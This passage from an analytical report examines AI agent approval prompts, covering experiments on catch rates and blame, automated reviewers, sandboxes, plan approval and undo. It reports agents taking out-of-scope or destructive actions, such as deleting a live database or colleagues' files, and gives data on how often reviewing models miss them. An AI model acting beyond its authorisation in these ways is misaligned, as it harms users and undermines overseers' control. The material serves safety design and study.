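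A provider could get much of this information when it changes its default settings. When Anthropic made automated review the default, it said users who had already chosen another default might get a one-time invitation to switch. If a provider staggered such a change at random over several weeks, it could compare users who already had the new default with those still waiting for it. It could also send the invitation to a random half of the users who had chosen prompts. Any difference in harm between the two halves would have to come from the users who accepted.

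Both designs compare prompts with automated review, which is easier to justify ethically than a comparison with no protection. Researchers could add a group with neither by restricting the agent to backed-up folders and counting the deletions that users ask to reverse. But people who know about the backup may read prompts less carefully.

If the groups with and without prompts suffered the same harm, the claim that asking first keeps users safe would be hard to defend. Much less harm in the group with prompts would refute the critics' premise that prompts stop little of the harm that appears in them.

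### Insert seeded tests

A *seeded test* is a harmless prompt that describes a dangerous action, inserted to see whether users refuse it. Testers in Anthropic's coding study, which used this kind of test, refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

An employer or provider that wants to repeat the exercise needs fewer tests than it might expect. The usual formula is

> number of tests = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

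where p is the expected catch rate, E is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 13.6% and a margin of five percentage points either way, this gives 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 0.0025, or about 181 tests. Halving the margin would take four times as many. A company with no idea what to expect should use p = 0.5, which requires 385.

If 200 employees each answer 50 prompts a day and one prompt in 500 is a seeded test, the company will have its 181 answers in about nine working days.

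The answers also have to be independent. Testing 18 people ten times each would produce 180 answers, but careful people would tend to refuse most of the test requests and careless people very few. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, those 180 answers give only as much precision as about 49 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly ten percentage points. Testing 181 people once each is better. But repeated tests can show whether a few people catch almost everything or everyone catches a little, which Anthropic's study couldn't.

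Seeded tests can overestimate or underestimate how often users catch real mistakes. A command to wipe the disk looks out of place when the user has asked for a change to a web page, so it may be easier to catch than a real mistake. The tests also increase the number of dangerous prompts users see. If one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful, adding one seeded test for every 500 real prompts triples that number, and users may become more alert. The measured catch rate would then apply only while testing continues. Researchers should also insert harmless prompts that look equally unfamiliar, to find out whether users recognise danger or just refuse anything strange.

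A test result can also go out of date. In an August 2026 post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, Schneier warns that even if clothing that supposedly confuses facial recognition passes a test, there is no reason to trust it against the next version of the software. Agents change just as quickly, so a catch rate measured in August may not apply to a model that proposes different commands in December.

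These tests deceive people, so employees should know in advance that some prompts will be fake, though not which ones. The software should reveal the test as soon as they answer. It also has to label the entry as a test in the log, or someone could later cite the approval of a fake prompt as evidence of carelessness. An employer shouldn't discipline anyone over a single answer, since most of Anthropic's testers would have failed too.

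Nobody could reasonably call the prompts theatre if users refused 80% of seeded dangerous commands and approved nearly everything else, but their answers would provide no protection if they refused ordinary commands as often as dangerous ones.

### Compare where prompts appear

If prompts exist to prevent harm, we should expect them before actions that are hard to undo. If they exist to protect the provider, we should expect them where someone might make a claim against it. These often coincide, so the informative cases are the ones where they don't:

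| | Provider faces little risk of claims | Provider faces more risk of claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Editing a draft | Buying a lamp that the store will take back |
| **Hard to undo** | Deleting the user's own work files | Sending customers' records to a stranger |

A provider that asks about the lamp but not the work files looks more concerned with disputes than with damage. In a proper test, one group of raters would score how reversible each action is, and another would score how much it exposes the provider to liability, without either group knowing which actions trigger a prompt. Researchers could then see which score better predicts the prompts.

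Published design advice favours the protection hypothesis. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, then blocking the most dangerous, allowing low-risk ones and asking a person about the rest. *AgenticOS* adds actions that create real-world commitments. This addition fits both the protection and liability hypotheses, since a contract can be hard to escape and also needs a responsible party.

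Confirmations in real products are harder to classify as protection or liability cover. Claude Code's countdown prompt before deleting the home folder looks protective, because Anthropic's terms already make users bear that loss. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation more reliably before financial transactions than in other cases, which might be because OpenAI was concerned about disputes or just because users care about their money.

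Michael and Roesner's walkthrough is the closest anyone has come to running this test on agents, although they didn't score actions for reversibility or legal risk. Some of their findings fit neither hypothesis. The email that ChatGPT's agent mode opened without asking was just as private as it would have been in chat mode, perhaps because a permission check is easier to add to a built-in connection than to a remote browser. Users also couldn't revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started afresh, but a reopened session kept its permissions. A product designed around protection should let users revoke access, though the developers may simply not have built that feature yet.

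Technical convenience and legal requirements are both confounders. If a company asks before every payment because a regulator requires it, the confirmations don't show the company's own priorities. The ethical problems are minor by comparison. Researchers need to use test accounts and dummy data, and should cancel anything they buy.

If agents asked for confirmation mainly before actions that are hard to reverse, even when the provider had no blame or liability to avoid, that would count against the critics' claim that confirmations shift responsibility to users. Defenders would have trouble explaining prompts that cluster around actions users might dispute but could easily reverse, with none before ruinous deletions. Even those prompts might prevent some harm.

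### Keep the prompt and change who pays

If a provider has to cover losses even when the user approved the action, prompts that protect users become more valuable to it, because it saves money whenever a user refuses a harmful action. The provider no longer has any use for a prompt that only produced evidence against users. If it then promptly removes or redesigns its prompts, the old ones were probably not the best protection it could offer.

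The nearest example is the UK's mandatory refunds for scam victims, to which banks responded by strengthening their controls. Employment law offers a rougher parallel. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, whereas agreements that held employers accountable for hiring or promotion targets increased those groups' numbers in management. Holding organisations accountable for results seems to have achieved more than checking that they had a procedure.

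Nobody has run this test on agents, and it would be difficult to randomise. A provider usually designs one product for everyone, so giving a guarantee to half of its users wouldn't show whether the provider redesigns the prompt. Researchers would have to compare providers, of which there are few, or find a change in the law that affects some products or losses but not others.

The EU's new product liability directive could be such a change, since providers can't use their contracts to avoid it. If agents start offering European consumers better backups or clearer deletion prompts than Americans get, the change in liability is a plausible reason. Finding no difference would be less informative, because many companies will ship the same version everywhere. American Express's planned guarantee would cover losses from an agent's purchases but not from its deletions, so researchers could also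 compare the agent's prompts for the two. But the card company would pay for the covered losses, so any pressure on the agent's provider would be indirect.

Anthropic bears the losses when an agent damages its own systems, and it uses automated review by default for all its internal work with Claude Code. It reports that this review stopped the agent from deleting jobs that were using hundreds of the company's GPUs. Anthropic gave most customers the same protection it had chosen for itself, which is modest evidence against the critics.

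The results could be misleading because models improve, competitors copy one another's features, and a provider that volunteers to pay may already be unusually safe. Someone must also bear the losses of people outside the guarantee during the test, so introducing the guarantee gradually would be fairer than taking an existing one away.

If providers changed nothing after they started paying for losses, the critics' claim about incentives would look weak, unless the losses were too small to matter. If providers quickly replaced confirmation prompts with something that prevented more harm, defenders of the prompts would have to explain why providers hadn't done so when users were paying.

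### Vary the click in a story about harm

The last test measures how people assign blame. Researchers would write a short story in which an agent destroys someone's data, and randomly vary whether the user clicked to approve. Participants would then divide the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used similar ratings on a 100-point scale, and people's answers typically varied by 20 to 30 points. With that much variation, about 100 people per version would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference, so this is the cheapest of the five tests.

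Two versions wouldn't be enough, though. An approval tells participants that the user consented, but also that she knew what was about to happen. To separate these, researchers need at least four:

1. The agent never asks.
2. The agent asks to delete "temporary files", and the user approves.
3. The agent asks to delete a named folder containing the neighbour's data, and the user approves.
4. The agent shows that same clear prompt, but it is the user's two-hundredth that day.

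Nobody seems to have published this experiment for an agent's approval prompt. The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues uses a suitable scenario about a shared server, but the agent in it never asks for approval.

The closest result comes from research on machines with a manual override. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that people assign more blame to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if that person had no time or ability to do so, as in some self-driving car crashes. People also preferred to have a manual mode even when it cost more and the automatic mode was more efficient, so users may ask for a feature that increases the blame they receive. An override also seems to shift some of the blame from other parties to the operator. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*, participants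 who read about robotic surgery, X-ray analysis and financial decisions held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator, but less so when an override existed.

An approval prompt is a more explicit chance to intervene than an unused override, so it probably adds at least as much blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI in stories about hacking. When the AI had medium agency, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking than on the one that gave the instructions. A user who only gives instructions may therefore start with the smaller share of blame, and approving the specific command could increase her share by bringing her closer to having done it herself.

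In four experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues asked about 1,800 people to judge mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants. Participants gave the human employee seven to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because they saw the AI as having less autonomy. This held even when participants imagined being the employee. The experiments weren't preregistered and involved no approval click, but they suggest that people shift some responsibility to the human even without a log showing that the human approved the action.

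A story can't reproduce a trial, where lawyers argue about the log and jurors deliberate. The experiment would harm nobody, but a company could use the results to find the wording that shifts the most blame to users. Faas and colleagues raise a similar worry. People in their study felt responsible whenever they had a real choice, so designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like control but can't prevent the harm.

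If approving an action didn't increase the user's share of the blame in any version, public opinion would no longer support the critics' argument, although contract law could still hold users to what they approved. Defenders say that responsibility should depend on control. It would be a problem for their view if people blamed users as much for approving a vague prompt, or the two-hundredth prompt of the day, as for approving a clear one they had time to read.

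### When one prompt does both

A prompt can prevent much harm and still shift responsibility to users. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in 1,000 orders, buying ten lamps instead of one. Each order wastes $360, and the provider refunds them all. The provider then adds a clear prompt showing the quantity and total price, and stops refunding orders that users approve. Users refuse 60% of the mistaken orders but bear the loss on the 40% they approve.

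| | No prompt, provider refunds | Clear prompt, no refunds |
|---|---|---|
| **Money wasted** | $360,000 | $144,000 |
| **Paid by the provider** | $360,000 | $0 |
| **Paid by users** | $0 | $144,000 |

A randomised trial would show that the prompt cut the waste by 60%, and seeded tests would show that users catch most of the mistakes. Experiments on blame would probably show that people hold users responsible for the other 400 orders. Both sides could cite sound evidence, but users would still be $144,000 worse off than before.

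A clearer prompt can both reduce harm and shift more responsibility to users. If it shows that the order is for ten lamps when the user asked for one, more users will refuse, but those who approve anyway will find it harder to claim that they didn't know. So a convincing record of consent doesn't show that a prompt is theatre. If the provider kept the clear prompt and continued to refund mistakes, and users stayed as careful as before, the waste would still fall to $144,000 and users would pay none of it.

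## Prompt designs and substitutes that prevent more harm

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether a better prompt helps people catch harmful actions. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file name and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restrictions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log, but put the user's restriction at the top and stated what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, this prompt showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but left the volunteer to decide whether that broke the rule.

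| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| **Exact details added** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| **Restrictions and log added** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| **Same facts, consequences assembled** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw the assembled consequences were both stricter and better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones than those who saw the short description. They caught 75.8% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 14.2% of benign ones, against 45.0% and 8.3% with the short description. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of request apart, was about 1.8, compared with about 1.3. To catch as many unsafe requests just by being stricter, volunteers with the short description would have had to refuse about 29%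 of benign ones.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Assembling the facts did 7.9 percentage points better than listing them in a log after adjustment, with an uncertainty range of 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The assembled version saved about five seconds per decision, but it didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with either prompt.

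Harmful requests are much rarer in real use, so preventing each additional harm would take much more reading. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the measured rates still hold, replacing short descriptions with assembled consequences would add about 15 hours of reading and 190 needless refusals for each additional harm prevented. If the provider used the better prompt only for a type of action that was harmful one time in 20, those figures would fall to about 18 minutes and four needless refusals.

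The prompt also depends on software that tracks where the agent's data came from. That software detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and the prompt can't warn users about violations the software misses. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 benign tasks instead of 104. They suggest leaving clear cases to the software and asking people about the uncertain ones.

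### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

The obvious way to reduce prompts is to ask only when a mistake would be permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reverse. They classified 203 of the tools as changing something, and 115 of those as having irreversible effects.

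They then replayed recorded agent runs to see when different rules would have triggered a prompt. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs and 29 in which they could identify the harmful action an attacker had induced.

| When the agent asks | Prompts in harmless runs | Harmful actions that trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Before high-severity actions** | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| **Before anything that changes data** | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
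| **By reversibility, with extra checks on data leaving** | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only about severe actions removed over 40% of the prompts but halved coverage of harmful actions. The reversibility rule covered every harmful action in this small sample but did not reduce the number of prompts. It caught 11 additional harmful actions, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result is stronger evidence about leaks than about permanent deletions.

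Actions are also hard to label correctly. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals. The correct label can also depend on circumstances. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box but not in a rich text editor, so a rule based only on the action of closing a tab can't predict whether the user will lose her work.

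### Approving a plan

Plan approval gives users one larger decision before the work starts. In Claude Code, they can also edit the plan in their own text editor or send it back. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, presumably because a mistaken approach is easier to spot in a plan than in a single command.

The drawback of approving a plan is that the user approves actions the agent hasn't yet worked out. "Remove temporary files" may look fine in a plan, but the command that carries it out could name the wrong folder. A plan protects the user better if it lists the folders the agent may change and software blocks changes to any others.

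Agents can also ask for confirmation at chosen points during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that balances the time users spend checking against the time they would lose by redoing work. In their experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But the study didn't measure harm, and redoing a step doesn't help once the agent has sent an email to the wrong person.

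### Automated review and what the user left out

The automated reviewer that Anthropic described in March 2026 works in two stages. A quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check of the actions it flagged cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route, and the user has to step in only if the blocks continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval.

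The reviewer can fail badly when the user hasn't said what is off limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user asked for the deletion of old files from certain projects but didn't say that colleagues' files should stay. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

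| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out-of-scope actions approved, limits unstated** | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| **Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated** | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| **Wanted actions blocked, limits unstated** | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| **Wanted actions blocked, limits stated** | 2% | 3% | 2% |

These results are much worse than the 89% block rate in Anthropic's coding study, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Here, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help, because it couldn't find out the limit either.

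Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. One question at the start, such as "Should I delete only your files?", might therefore prevent more harm than a dozen later confirmations. Real users would state their limits less completely than the researchers, who took them from the answer key. The finding is also in tension with auto mode, which, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

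Another option is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected data-sharing decisions from 205 people and built a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. That could spare users many routine questions, but a system that learns from careless approvals will predict more of them. Even when the prediction is correct, the user hasn't consented to sharing the data.

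### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach, so it works even when both the user and the reviewer make a mistake. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates this limit from the rules on when Codex must ask for approval. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 93% stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. After reading about auto mode's new default, Willison said he was more inclined to find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

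Most of the extra work of using a sandbox is setup, because someone has to configure each new capability and many useful tasks need network access or files outside the sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. Davidov wanted his wife's desktop organised, so a sandbox that allowed the job might have included the photographs.

People can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems during development work. They add that users keep widening an agent's access by clicking "always allow", while products offer no systematic way to narrow it again.

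### Delay and undo

Undo is the only one of these designs that can help after everyone has missed the mistake, but the software has to save whatever a reversal would need before acting. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that do this, such as by copying a database's structure and contents before deleting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and ways to reverse effects outside the agent's own system were even rarer.

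Restoring an old version can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file always erased edits made after the agent's mistake. Merging the versions preserved a later edit in a different paragraph, but when the edits overlapped, the software had to leave the decision to a person.

A backup can't recall a private email once it has been sent, but a provider could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. It could also keep deleted files for 30 days, as iCloud did for the Davidovs. A delay does little harm when nothing is urgent, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

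The designs would probably have handled three of the mistakes discussed earlier as follows:

| | Davidov's photographs | Yue's emails | Ten lamps instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt with consequences** | Helps if it mentions the photographs | Helps if it repeats her instruction to wait | Shows ten beside her request for one |
| **Plan approval** | Helps only if the plan names the folder | Helps if the plan lists the messages | Misses an error made at checkout |
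| **Automated review** | Might treat "temporary files" as permission | Should block it, unless her instruction has been lost | Should notice the mismatch |
| **Sandbox** | Fails if the folder is inside | Works if the agent can only read email | Works only with a spending limit |
| **Undo** | Works, as it did through iCloud | Works if the messages go to the trash | Depends on the store's returns policy |

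### How automated review became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Hall (2026) confirmed the date in *PSA*, for the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock at first had to opt in, so that administrators could review the change. Later versions start these customers in auto mode too. But unless the developer chooses otherwise, scripts that run Claude Code without a person present start in Manual mode and deny any action that would need approval.

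Besides its own studies, Anthropic cited one customer, the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. Without automated review, engineers like these would often have let their agents act with no review at all.

Codex, Cursor and Qwen Code also offer automated review. OpenAI released the Codex reviewer in April 2026, and by the end of that month it handled most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens. Users still have to turn it on. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April and found that 15 used user approval and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. The count of zero already looked doubtful, since Anthropic had described auto mode in March.

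### Who is responsible when a model approves

Anthropic's terms never depended on users clicking to approve each action, so switching to automated review leaves them unchanged, though it does affect how convincing they seem. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, recalls turning on auto mode himself in June, when "if it went wrong that was on me". He considers a default different because it also applies to people who never thought about it.

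Without a confirmation click, a dispute will depend more on what the user typed at the start. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them sufficiently. Claude Code's reviewer is supposed to be strict about authorisation. To have a shared branch's history overwritten, the user has to name the branch, and "you can force-push" isn't enough. An instruction that names the branch is better evidence of an informed decision than a click on "Yes", because the user had to know what she was allowing in order to write it.

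If the reviewer approves an action the user never mentioned, she can argue that the provider chose the model, wrote its rules and switched it on. The provider can reply that it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells people to review sensitive operations themselves. That reply is weaker against a beginner who can't tell which operations are sensitive. But the research on manual overrides suggests that jurors might still blame her for not switching to Manual mode, which takes one keystroke.

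Holding a user responsible is easier to justify when she has overridden a block. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, she can select one denied action and approve a single retry. The reviewing model takes her approval into account but can deny the action again. A user who sees one such request a week has time to read it, and knows that a model has already blocked the action. But she also needs to know why it was blocked. In most Claude Code sessions, the reason given is just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which doesn't identify the file that would leave her computer.

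If responsibility should follow control, the user should bear the loss from an action she named, and the provider should bear it when its reviewer allows something she ruled out. Responsibility is harder to assign when she never stated the limit, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The agent could easily have asked her before it started, so there is a good case for making the provider pay in those cases too.

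### What to build, log and disclose

A provider that mainly wanted to prevent harm would use different designs for different actions, and keep records that show whether they work:

| Action | What to build | What to log | What a court or regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editing project files** | Version history instead of prompts | The earlier version | How often restoring fails or erases later work |
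| **Deleting personal files** | A copy kept for 30 days, and a prompt only when copying is impossible | What the prompt displayed and whether a copy existed | Why the agent could delete files permanently |
| **Sending private data** | A list of allowed recipients, and a prompt with consequences for anyone else | Where the data came from | Catch and false refusal rates for that prompt |
| **Buying things** | A spending limit that software enforces, and a comparison of the request with the cart | The original request and the final cart | Who paid for mistakes that users approved |

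Users should be able to get these records too. Codex already saves transcripts of its automated reviews on the user's computer by default, so users don't have to rely on the provider to tell them what the reviewer considered.

Providers should also publish error rates in a form that outsiders can interpret. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting how often a reviewer misses harmful actions explain how they labelled the actions, which limits the user had stated, and what information the reviewer had. Without those details, a provider could truthfully advertise a miss rate of either 8% or 67% for the same product. It would also help to know how often users approve an action after the reviewer has blocked it, since a high rate would suggest that they approve escalated prompts without scrutiny as well.

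A regulator could set targets instead of requiring more confirmations, and let providers decide how to meet them. For example, it could set the minimum share of dangerous actions planted in a test that the whole system must stop, and the maximum share of ordinary actions it may block. A small company could afford a test of a few hundred actions. The regulator would have to choose the actions itself and include some with incomplete instructions. Otherwise, providers could pass by stopping only the most obvious dangers.
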